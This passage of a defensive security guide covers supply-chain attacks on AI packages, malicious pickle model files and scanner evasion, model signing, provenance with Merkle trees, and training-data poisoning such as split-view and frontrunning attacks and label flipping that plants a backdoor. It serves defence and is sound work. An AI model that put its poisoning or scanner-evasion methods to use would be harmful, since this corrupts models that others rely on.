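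Blocking outbound traffic and using short-lived keys would have reduced the harm. In the October attack, criminals were trying stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload. Many one-hour keys would have expired by then.

### Attacks on AI packages from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store for Python packages. PyTorch, a library that many teams use to train models, needed a different package with the same name, which its developers kept on their own server. Python's installer downloaded the public one instead, so people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December could receive malware that copied files and login keys from their machines.

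Later attackers took over genuine packages. According to PyPI, attackers gained control first of the automated build for Ultralytics, an image-recognition library, and then of its publishing key. Between 4 and 7 December 2024, they released several versions that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Checking the spelling of a package's name does not prevent this, because the name and the account are both real.

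Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack on the Python package LiteLLM to 19 March 2026, when attackers compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build always installed the latest Trivy without checking it. The malicious Trivy stole the build's credentials, and on 24 March the attackers used them to publish their own LiteLLM releases. Three days later they did the same to Telnyx, another Python package.

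PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious Telnyx versions were available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. LiteLLM's executives say in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that their package's malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more plausible because, at its estimate of about 1,700 installations a minute across all LiteLLM versions, there would have been only about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes.

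On 11 May, a separate attack hit more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and two on PyPI. One of those was the AI developer Mistral's official package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack.

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, as it announced in its *Security Update* (2026), but attackers still got through in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the breach to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff quickly noticed and removed the file, but nobody revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub login belonging to the owner of all the company's code. The attacker then used that login to steal credentials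 from two engineers.

LiteLLM normally required an account locked to a physical device in its office to approve each release, but it had relaxed the rule that same week so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. On 21 October, the attacker switched off the protections on the release code, pointed it at a malicious copy, started the release with one stolen login and approved it with another. One attacker with two stolen logins can therefore satisfy a two-person rule. The insurer could require each approver to touch a physical security key for every release, though Jensen and Wang note that the owner's login could have removed even the stricter rule.

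That release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and PyPI froze it by 13:23. LiteLLM took until 14:20 to remove the container images, partly because it had to wake the people who had access. Martin reports that the security firm Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, and that no organization had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

On 17 November, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, 33 minutes apart. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the total exposure at about 45 minutes. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also reports the attack. At the package's usual rate of 190,000 downloads a month, about 200 downloads would occur in that time. The second version tried to obtain the identity tokens that automated jobs on GitHub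 can request, and the tokens' short expiry alone doesn't prevent this.

Download counts are a poor measure of damage, because an automated build may install the same package hundreds of times a day, while a single installation on the wrong machine could expose a company's whole claims archive. The insurer needs to know which of its machines installed a bad version, so it should keep each job's package list with its log. LiteLLM advised anyone who had run the October version on an internet-connected computer to replace every password and key the computer could reach. Without package lists, a company would have to do this for all its machines.

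### Controlling packages

The insurer can start with an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages, and set every installer to use only that server. When a data scientist requests a package, a reviewer confirms that it is the right project and that the team needs it. The mirror then copies that version and its dependencies. It must not fetch a public package that has the same name as an internal one, or the torchtriton attack could work again. Many mirrors copy whatever is new on PyPI whenever someone requests it, which saves bandwidth but also passes along malware.

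Each project also needs a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March simply took the latest version. LiteLLM's official container image pinned its dependencies to fixed versions, and customers using it escaped the March attack, according to a notice that METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats. In October the attacker also published malicious container images, so using the image instead of the package was no longer enough protection.

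Some teams mistake the output of pip freeze, a common Python command, for a lock file. The output lists package names and versions but no hashes, and PyPI warns that it doesn't qualify. Build tools need to be pinned as well as packages, since attackers got into LiteLLM through an unpinned Trivy. PyPI advises developers to pin these tools to a hash of the exact code, because an attacker who takes over a project can move its version labels to different code.

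Pinning protects the insurer only until it updates, so a waiting period is useful too. PyPI suggests setting installers to ignore new releases, for example those less than three days old, to give researchers time to find malware. The LiteLLM, Telnyx and Agent Framework attacks of 2026 all ended in under four hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. But the malicious torchtriton package stayed up for about five days over the holidays, so a three-day wait would have let it in on the fourth day. A week seems better for a training environment, where new features are rarely urgent.

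These durations come only from attacks that somebody noticed. Malware that does nothing for a month would outlast any reasonable waiting period. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scan for known vulnerabilities and letting urgent updates through. The insurer should grant that exception only when an independent body such as CISA has published a notice about the flaw, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

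### Why opening a model file can run code

A downloaded model can be as dangerous as a software package if its file format lets code run during loading. A file in Python's pickle format contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python follows them in order when it loads the file. These instructions can call almost any function on the computer. This makes it easier to save complicated objects, but it also lets an attacker add an instruction that downloads and runs a program. The attack happens while the model is loading, and the model may work perfectly afterward.

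According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers reported in February 2024 that about a hundred models on Hugging Face ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loading program to follow. It begins with an index giving the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is the numbers, which the program copies into memory. To run code through such a file, an attacker would have to find a programming error in the loader, which is much harder than writing a line of Python.

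A safetensors file doesn't make the whole download safe, though. Some models come with Python scripts that define unusual parts of their design, and the loading software will run them if the user permits it. The insurer should leave that permission off by default and review any such script as it would other outside code.

*PickleBall* (Kellas et al., 2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. Most of these files are harmless, but a company can't tell which ones from the format alone. In 2025, PyTorch began opening them by default in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions, so many ordinary models load and most attacks fail. That same year, PyTorch disclosed a flaw in older versions that let an attacker bypass the restriction, so the protection depends on keeping PyTorch up to date.

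Booth and colleagues give safe formats a low priority, and their task PW.6.1 only asks organizations to consider using them. The task deserves a higher rating for a company that downloads models. Refusing pickle takes almost no effort when the same model is available in safetensors, and it removes a simple and proven method of attack.

### What scanners can find

Model file scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without executing them. They look for functions that a model shouldn't need, such as those that start programs or open network connections. This catches careless attacks and requires few resources. But an attacker can use a function that the scanner's developers didn't think of, and a scanner that flags every unfamiliar function will delay many legitimate models.

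An attacker can also exploit differences between how the scanner and Python read a file. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face with malicious instructions at the beginning and damaged data after them. Python ran the instructions before it reached the damage. The hub's scanner failed on the damaged file and didn't flag it. A gate should therefore reject a model if its scan ends in an error.

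Scanning is most useful for files that the insurer can't refuse outright, including packages and the scripts that accompany a model. A clean scan is a weak reason to accept a pickle file. If the insurer needs a model that exists only in pickle, it can open the file on a temporary machine with no network connection or credentials, save the weights as safetensors and delete the machine. The conversion removes any malicious instructions in the file, but it copies the weights exactly, including any backdoor in them.

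### What a signature on a model proves

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The insurer recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks who signed it. Covering the whole folder matters because an attacker might change only a small script stored next to the weights.

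The insurer has to decide in advance whose signature it expects. Anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature from an unknown person shows only that this person signed it. The gate should hold a short list of developers and the exact identity each one uses for signing.

A malicious file can have a valid signature. LiteLLM acknowledged that its own system had "built, signed and published" the October malware. The company has since replaced its stored signing key with temporary keys tied to an identity, so there is no permanent key to steal. However, an attacker who controls the release system can still use it to sign malware. After the March attack, LiteLLM had also adopted a PyPI feature that helps users notice releases that didn't come through a project's normal process. The October release did, so it would probably have passed that check.

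A developer can also sign a backdoored model in good faith, just as the labeling vendor could sign a file with mislabeled records in it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that two training runs don't produce exactly the same weights, so an outsider who repeats the training can't use a hash to confirm that the model came from the process its developer describes.

### A gate for three candidate models

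The insurer can combine these checks in a promotion gate. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes one for outside artifacts. The developer submits the model with claims about it, including its hash, format, scan results, required permissions and whether it contains custom code. The gate checks the format first and refuses unsafe loading. It then verifies any signatures and provenance records, and scans the files. A company with suitable tools can also load the model in an isolated environment and watch for unexpected programs or network connections. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact, and records the reason for each decision.

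Suppose the insurer is considering three base models of similar quality. The scanner finds nothing suspicious in any of them.

| Candidate | Format | Signature | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Pickle | None | Quarantine | Find or make a safetensors copy and confirm the source; block if a test load behaves suspiciously |
| Model B | Safetensors | None | Quarantine | Confirm the source another way |
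| Model C | Safetensors | Valid, from the expected developer | Allow into evaluation | Test the model's behavior |

Model A resembles an example from Tan and colleagues in which the gate quarantines an unsigned model in an unsafe format. The insurer could convert the file, but it has little reason to because two similar models are available.

Model B can't run code when it loads, but nobody has shown where it came from. Someone may have copied a well-known model, altered the weights and uploaded it under a similar name. A reviewer can look for a hash on the developer's website and compare it with the file's hash. If the two match, the insurer can record the check and release the model from quarantine. A published hash is weaker evidence than a signature. Rejecting every unsigned model would therefore be safer in principle, but it could rule out good models whose developers don't sign their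 work.

Model C goes forward, but only into the evaluation environment, because none of the gate's checks has shown how it behaves. ETSI's provision 5.2.3-3 requires organizations to evaluate released models again before using them, even if the developer has published good results. The insurer can repeat some of the developer's tests, since a very different score may mean the file is damaged or substituted, and then try the model on its own insurance claims. The section "Testing the trained model and recovering from poisoned data" covers tests for backdoors. The approval applies only to the hash that the insurer tested, so a new version of Model C has to go through the gate again.

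The gate is a design, and nobody has yet measured how well it works. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on a package attack like the torchtriton one, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score, so their plan to count false alarms on harmless files is at least as important. They acknowledge that scanning can't fully detect backdoors, and they don't claim that the gate would stop attackers who adapt to it.

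The insurer can check its gate in an afternoon. It can submit a pickle file whose only instruction is to create an empty text file, a model with one altered byte, and a package published that morning. The gate should stop all three, and the text file should never appear. The insurer should also submit ten ordinary models that its data scientists have asked for. If the gate holds up most of these, people will soon look for a way around it.

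## Recording where training data came from and proving it has not changed

The insurer's million training records need their own intake procedure because the gate for outside models doesn't check them. The procedure has to run when the data arrives, because nobody can later reconstruct what a web page contained when a script copied it. *Datasig* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, claims that most organizations can't say which data they used to train a model. The firm was launching a tool for this problem, but the claim is plausible for any company where data scientists keep their own copies of a dataset.

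### The intake procedure

The insurer can use the same six steps for every delivery, whether it is a vendor's file or a night's worth of web pages:

1. A named person approves the source after finding out who runs it and how they protect the data.
2. The delivery goes to an isolated machine, where automatic tools scan it for malware and damaged files.
3. A script records where the data came from, the date and time of collection, and who or what collected it.
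4. The script hashes every record, and the insurer signs the result.
5. The data store keeps the delivery as a new version and never overwrites an old one.
6. Each training job recomputes the hashes before it loads the data, and stops if they differ.

For the first step, ETSI's provision 5.1.2-7 requires a due diligence assessment of any external provider. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) calls this approach "Know Your Supplier" and applies it to both ordinary and AI-specific security risks. At a labeling vendor, a worker who reuses an old password may be a bigger danger than an expert in data poisoning. Using an isolated machine follows advice in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2026), which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) issued with agencies from several other countries.

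Under ETSI provision 5.2.4-2.1, the minimum to record is the source of the data, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time the developer obtained it. The time matters because a page that was harmless in the morning may be poisoned by the afternoon. The insurer should also give each data record a number that stays with it through cleaning and masking. Otherwise, the insurer may know that it downloaded a bad page but not which prepared records came from that page.

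NSA and its partners recommend signature methods designed to resist quantum computers. These may be worth using even for claim notes, because a company might need to rely on its training records for ten years or more, and someone with a future quantum computer could forge an older kind of signature.

The same agencies recommend an append-only store, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change existing ones. If a script masks the names in a note, the masked note becomes a new entry with a description of the change. Each prepared version needs its own hash and links to the version it came from and the exact script that produced it. If the script always gives the same output for the same input, a reviewer can run it again and confirm that the hashes match.

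The insurer will sometimes have to delete a record, for instance when a customer has a legal right to have it removed. NSA and its partners accept that an append-only store may need exceptions for old material. The insurer can delete the text, keep the hash and a dated note of the reason, and create a new version without the record. The old version will fail its check, so no job should train on it again.

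When the hash check before training fails, NSA and its partners advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database to find out what changed. People will be tempted to recompute the hash and carry on, especially near a deadline, so the training job shouldn't have permission to approve a new hash. The job should also read from a locked copy, since an attacker could otherwise alter the data between the check and the training. An ordinary server can hash a million notes of 2,000 characters, about two gigabytes, in under a minute, so the time required is no reason to skip the check.

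### When the origin is unknown

Some records will arrive with gaps. Suppose 40,000 of the insurer's older notes came from a smaller company it bought years ago, and the transfer lost the adjusters' names and the dates of entry. Booth and colleagues want teams to document such records under task PW.3.2. The insurer should mark the missing fields "unknown" rather than leave them blank, because a blank could also mean that a script failed. It can still record which system held the notes, when they first appeared there, who approved their use and their current hashes.

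ETSI requires an operator that uses poorly documented models or components to justify the choice in writing and to add controls that reduce the risk. The same rule makes sense for data. The insurer might justify using these 40,000 notes on the grounds that they describe types of claim that the newer notes rarely cover. It should keep them in a separate group so that it can retrain without them if a problem emerges. If the model does just as well without them, leaving them out is simpler.

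Public datasets have similar gaps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project that documented licensing and attribution problems across widely used text collections. The paper also mentions using a model to infer missing origins, and warns that the model may invent an answer or confirm what its user already believes. If the insurer uses a model this way, it should label the inferred origins as guesses and store them separately from recorded facts. The insurer should also hash the origin fields along with the text, because an attacker who can edit those fields could make a poisoned record appear to come from a trusted adjuster.

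### One hash for a million records

A single hash of the whole dataset can show that something changed, but not which record. A Merkle tree can identify the record because it hashes each one separately, then combines the hashes in pairs. For a dataset of four records, a program hashes each record to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It joins h1 and h2 and hashes the result to get h12, then does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34. Finally, it joins h12 and h34 and hashes them to get the final hash, called the root. Altering a label in record 3 changes h3, which changes h34 and therefore the root.

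The insurer can also use the tree to prove that one record belongs to the dataset without revealing the others. For record 3, the insurer hands over the record, h4 and h12. The person checking hashes record 3, combines the result with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12, and compares the outcome with the signed root. The proof needs two extra hashes because going from four records to one root takes two rounds of combining hashes in pairs.

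*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the proof needs about log₂(n) hashes for n records. One million hashes become 500,000 after the first round of pairing, 250,000 after the second, and a single root after the twentieth, because 2²⁰ (1,048,576) is just over one million. The insurer can therefore use 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that a given record is among its one million without revealing the other 999,999. If the insurer stores the whole tree, about 64 megabytes, it can also find a single altered record quickly by starting at the root and following whichever branch no longer matches.

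Hashes can leak information about short records. Someone who suspects that a record consists of a claim number and the words "pay at once" can hash that text and check whether the result appears in the tree. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* describes the usual remedy of adding a secret random number, called a nonce, before hashing, so that an outsider would have to guess the nonce too. When the insurer deletes a customer's record, it should also delete the nonce, because anyone who obtained the nonce could still use the remaining hash to confirm a guess.

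A root can't be used to judge how similar two datasets are, because changing one comma produces a completely different root. Trail of Bits designed its Datasig tool to produce compact fingerprints that let someone compare two datasets for similarity without seeing the raw data. The insurer could use these fingerprints to check whether a vendor's "new" delivery is mostly last year's file.

A root also doesn't prove that the training job used the data. A dishonest team could sign the root of a clean dataset and train on another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its system establishes the integrity of the records but not the correctness of the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes cryptographic proofs of which batches of data went into which updates. The insurer doesn't need these proofs, because it controls the training environment and its job logs already record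 the dataset's hash. Tan and colleagues propose binding that hash to the finished model in a signed statement (see "Keeping records that others can verify").

The signed root needs protection from the people who handle the data. *Sentry* (2025) argues for checking datasets and models at every step of the pipeline, and uses signatures and a transparency log, a shared list whose old entries are hard to alter undetected. An internal log run by the insurer's security team would serve the same purpose on a smaller scale.

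### A working example with vehicle sounds

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) built both an attack on training labels and a Merkle tree to stop it. The data consisted of about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne, of which 84% were cars and about 3% were trucks. Dahme changed the labels of 48 trucks to "car", trained a small model, and repeated the training with three random starting points. On average, the poisoned models classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while their overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as the clean model's.

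The damage barely showed in the overall score because trucks are rare. If a class makes up 3% of the test set, a model can get every member wrong and lose at most three percentage points of accuracy. A model that always answered "car" would score about 84% on this data. The insurer has the same problem if only 2% of its claims deserve a fraud investigation.

Dahme's defense computes a hash for each recording from its identifier, its label, the sound file and the processed version of the sound that the model learns from. A Merkle tree combines the hashes, and the developer signs its root. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the root and stops if it differs from the signed one, which happens if even one label has changed.

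The paper tests the attack much more thoroughly than the defense. Dahme reports that a poisoned list of labels made the program abort, but gives no figures for speed or for how often harmless changes would stop a run. The attack figures also need some caution, because one experiment supposedly relabeled 192 trucks when the training set contained only about 182. All the results come from one small model, and "How much poisoned data an attack needs" covers larger experiments.

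The bigger weakness is that Dahme builds the hash tree after processing the recordings, so it includes whatever labels exist at that point. The paper lists a compromised labeling vendor among the possible attackers, but the vendor's false labels would already be in the data, and the tree would protect them along with the correct ones. Like the vendor's 500 mislabeled records, data that an attacker poisoned before intake passes every check in this procedure, a limit that NCSC-NZ also notes.

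Dahme nevertheless concludes that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defense. The paper's own comparison of controls doesn't support this, because Dahme also credits a count of errors in each class with catching the label attack. That count can work even if the attacker changed the labels before hashing, as long as the test labels are correct. The insurer needs both controls, since the hashes would reveal a change to a single record that no error count would reveal.

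### Two attacks on web data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get poisoned material into datasets collected from the web. Both exploit the delay between one person choosing a page and another training on it.

Split-view poisoning affects datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Large image collections often take this form, because distributing billions of pictures is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. The maintainer publishes addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Users who download the dataset after that get different pictures from the ones the maintainer saw, although the list hasn't changed.

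Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Controlling at least 0.01% of any of them would have cost no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, 0.01% is roughly 40,000 images. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some domains had already expired.

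To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers also bought some of the expired domains, returned only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none. NCSC-NZ asserts in its guidance that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but names no incident in its case study.

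In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a page on a site that anyone can edit just before a snapshot program copies it. The edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverses it on the site. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many AI developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. In 2022 the snapshot program went through articles in a predictable order on the 1st and 20th of each month, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

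The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and into 0.95% to 25.3% of articles in other languages. NSA and its partners repeat the 6.5% figure as what attackers could achieve, but the researchers calculated it from past edits and changed nothing on Wikipedia. They expected blocked accounts and limits on rapid editing to keep a real attacker below that figure.

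### Which defenses followed

Maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each picture, so that users can discard any download that doesn't match. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download tool.

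Adoption has been patchy, though. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared also lacked such hashes. COYO-700M has only perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image and can be fooled by an attacker. The PyPI page for img2dataset still lists COYO-700M as an example of a dataset to download from a list of addresses. Two older face datasets did include proper hashes, but most of the popular download scripts never checked them. A company that uses a public list should therefore confirm that the hashes exist and that its download tool verifies them.

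Strict checking also discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 copy of one dataset with the images at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Most of the rest of those still online had probably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A user who enforced the hashes would have lost two-thirds of the dataset, which may explain why some maintainers are reluctant to adopt strict checking.

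For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested saving articles in random order, or holding each snapshot while trusted editors reverse bad changes. Randomizing the order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles, assuming editors catch vandalism in two and a half hours on average. Holding a snapshot for a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from about 50% to 90%. Neither measure would stop a subtle edit that looks correct to a human reader.

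Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, has since changed its snapshots, though staff didn't present the change as a defense against poisoning. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, records a decision to publish monthly instead of twice a month and to introduce a new export system. Staff described the new files as more stable and had no plan to remove the old system's file of articles and templates. A company that trains on Wikipedia can protect itself by waiting a few weeks after a snapshot and dropping any text that editors have since removed.

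### What each kind of source can offer

The insurer has three sources of training data and will soon have a fourth, adjusters' corrections to the model's decisions. It may also want to use a language model to write extra examples of rare claims. The table shows how much records and hashes can prove about each source.

| Source | What the insurer can establish | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
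| Own claim notes | Who entered each note and when; no change since export | Whether the claimant and the adjuster told the truth |
| Web pages | Address, time and exact text received | Who wrote the page, and why |
| Adjusters' corrections | Which account made each correction, and to which model version's answer | Whether the account's owner made it, and honestly |
| Model-generated text | Which model, version, instructions and settings produced it | Whether that model has a bias or a backdoor |
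| Labeling vendor | Who labeled each record; no change since signing | Whether the labels are right |

The insurer can be most sure of the 700,000 claim notes because it controls the system that holds them. If it hashes each note at export, it can compare the hashes at the next export. Notes on closed claims should rarely change, so if 300 of them have new hashes a year later, the insurer should find out who edited them. This check would catch an employee who rewrites old decisions about a favored repair shop, but not an adjuster who recorded false decisions in the first place or a claimant whose story was untrue.

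For the 100,000 web texts, the insurer can avoid split-view poisoning by downloading each page once and storing the text. Its staff should label the stored copy, not the live page, or they may approve one text while the model learns from another. The insurer can also look up when each domain last changed owners and set aside pages from domains with a new owner.

None of this makes the pages trustworthy. NSA and its partners note that data crawled directly from the web has no trusted curator and no original version to compare against. They suggest accepting a claim only if many different sites repeat it, though a fraud ring can set up many sites. They also advise against using such data for now if an organization can't check it properly. The insurer would do better to choose a few hundred sites that a person has reviewed. If it can't spare the staff for that, it should drop the web texts,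 since they are only a tenth of the data and the least traceable part.

Adjusters' corrections arrive continuously, so a single check at the start isn't enough. ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback. The insurer can collect a month's corrections into one batch and put it through intake like any other delivery. For each correction, the insurer should record the account, the time, the model version and the original answer. Someone has to review these records to notice, for example, that one account submitted 400 corrections that all favor the same repair shop.

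Generated text has nearly perfect provenance, because the insurer can record everything about how it made the text. It should also store the text, since running the same model again may produce different wording. The text is still only as reliable as the model that produced it. NCSC-NZ advises preferring real data, or giving it more weight, because generated data can introduce bias. The insurer should also ask its vendor whether the labelers use language models, because if they do, some supposedly human labels are generated data of unknown origin.

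### What a supplier's certificate is worth

NSA and its partners advise companies to strongly consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. A vendor that has never inspected its labels can sign honestly, because it knows of no compromised data. The certificate makes a named person responsible and may support a legal claim later, but it is very weak evidence that the data is uncompromised.

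The insurer could ask its vendor for a more useful certificate, one that states which checks the vendor ran, on which version of the file, who ran them and how many records failed. The certificate should also include the file's hash, because otherwise the vendor could check one file and deliver another. NSA and its partners would ideally like suppliers to state their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. The contract should also require the vendor to report any incident promptly, as NCSC-NZ recommends, because the insurer may have trained on the data months before the vendor discovers a break-in.

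The insurer can verify part of the vendor's work itself. If it supplied the 200,000 texts, it can hash them before sending them and again, with the labels removed, when they return. If the hashes differ, someone altered a text when they should only have added a label.

The labels are harder to protect, and the earlier someone signs them, the fewer people can change them unnoticed. The vendor's signature protects them only once the vendor signs the file. If each labeler signs a day's work, a manager at the vendor can't change it unnoticed before the vendor signs. Signed labels can still be wrong, so the insurer has to check the contents of the records to find bad ones. When it finds the first, it can use the signature to identify the labeler and examine that person's other work.

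## Checking data for errors, duplicates and drift

After recording a delivery's hash and origin, the insurer still has to check whether the contents make sense. Most faults will be accidents. The vendor might export claim amounts in cents instead of dollars, or a script might drop the last field of every record. Software can catch many of these mistakes in seconds, before the insurer trains a model on the data.

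### Rules for each new batch

A schema is a written description of valid data. It lists the expected fields, the type of each field, the permitted range of each number and the permitted categories. The insurer's schema for labeled claims might include these rules:

- every record has a number, and no number appears twice;
- the label is "pay at once", "review" or "investigate";
- the claim amount is not negative, and the accident happened before the claim;
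- at least 99% of the records labeled "investigate" give a reason.

A program checks each batch against the schema and then compares it with earlier batches, because a batch can match the schema and still be wrong. For example, if a vendor usually sends 20,000 records and today's file has 3,000, the export probably went wrong.

Two systems from large technology companies shaped this practice. One is TensorFlow Data Validation (TFDV), which Google built into its internal machine-learning platform, where hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from better training methods, so a company should look after its data as carefully as its other production systems.

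Amazon's system, Deequ, applies the idea of a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of a program, to data. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes how a user states a rule and the software works out which counts it needs, computes them and reports any rule that failed. One example in the paper gives a warning when a batch's size is more than three standard deviations from the past average, and an error at four. Five machines could compute such measures for about 120 million product records in under a minute.

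Schelter and colleagues report encouraging lessons from Amazon's users but give no counts of errors caught or false alarms. Teams did less checking by eye, and some data producers set their systems to stop publishing when a check failed. Producers and users of the same data could also share their rules. The insurer can do the same by giving its vendor the schema to check data against before each delivery.

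Both tools can suggest rules based on a sample of the data, which saves work but needs supervision. In one of Amazon's tests, on 5,180 Twitter accounts, Deequ examined a tenth of the data and suggested a list of ten valid language codes. The rule failed on accounts in rarer languages such as Hungarian, but the failure also led the researchers to a real fault in the data, which used both "en-gb" and "en-GB" for British English.

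*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) reports that the tools TFDV, Deequ and Great Expectations are now widely used. Amazon, Google and Databricks sell similar checks as part of their cloud services. Chen and colleagues measured how well suggested rules work when nobody edits them. They ran 60 programs on batches of data corrupted in various ways, which gave 827 cases where the corruption did not harm the program and 673 where it did. They also tested their own system, PrismaDV, which uses a language model to read the program's code and write rules to suit it.

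| Source of the rules | False alarms in 827 harmless cases | Misses in 673 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ's suggestions | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| TFDV's suggestions | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |

PrismaDV got the best overall score but let through almost half of the harmful batches. The errors were artificial and a language model wrote the programs, so an insurer shouldn't expect the same rates. Still, Deequ's unedited suggestions raised far too many false alarms for daily use. The insurer would do better to write rules by hand for the dozen or so fields that matter most and treat suggestions as a first draft.

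The insurer also has to decide what happens when data fails a check. The practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) use some checks that flag data for review and others that halt the pipeline until somebody fixes the problem. An unknown label should halt the insurer's pipeline, since no correct record can have one, but an unusually long claim note only needs a flag. *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) describes a design that quarantines a failed batch and alerts the engineers, so the rest of the data remains usable.

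A schema can require a text field but can't define what makes a claim note sensible, so teams measure simple properties of the text. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small language models, describes keeping only documents of 50 to 100,000 words that a language-identification program scores as English. The insurer would need a lower minimum because many claim notes are short. It could also count the "[NAME]" markers in each masked batch. A sudden fall in the count would suggest that the masking program had failed and that customers' names were about to enter the exploration environment.

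### Finding near-duplicates

If one insurance claim appears forty times in the training data, the model gives it too much weight and may memorize it. *Merlin* (2026) cites 2022 work by Lee and colleagues in which removing exact repeated passages cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold. Less memorization also means that someone could extract fewer customers' details from an insurer's model.

The record hashes from intake reveal only exact copies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reported that exact matching identified 5.81% of 13,197 real chatbot prompts as duplicates, while MinHash, a method for finding near-duplicates, identified 31.32%.

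MinHash is useful because a million records form about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. It starts by breaking each record into overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. The similarity of two records is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both combined. If two records contain 100 distinct sequences between them and share 80, their similarity is 0.8.

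A program then applies a hash function to every sequence in a record and keeps only the smallest result. The chance that two records have the same smallest result equals their similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions and groups the results. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large multilingual text collection, used 14 groups of eight. Two records become a candidate pair if all eight results match in at least one group. For records with similarity S, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − S⁸)¹⁴, which is 92% at a similarity of 0.8 and 5% at 0.5.

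The settings matter more than the stated threshold. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) reports using 20 groups of 13 to target a similarity of 0.8. By the same formula, that setup would miss about a third of pairs at exactly 0.8 but find nearly all pairs at 0.9.

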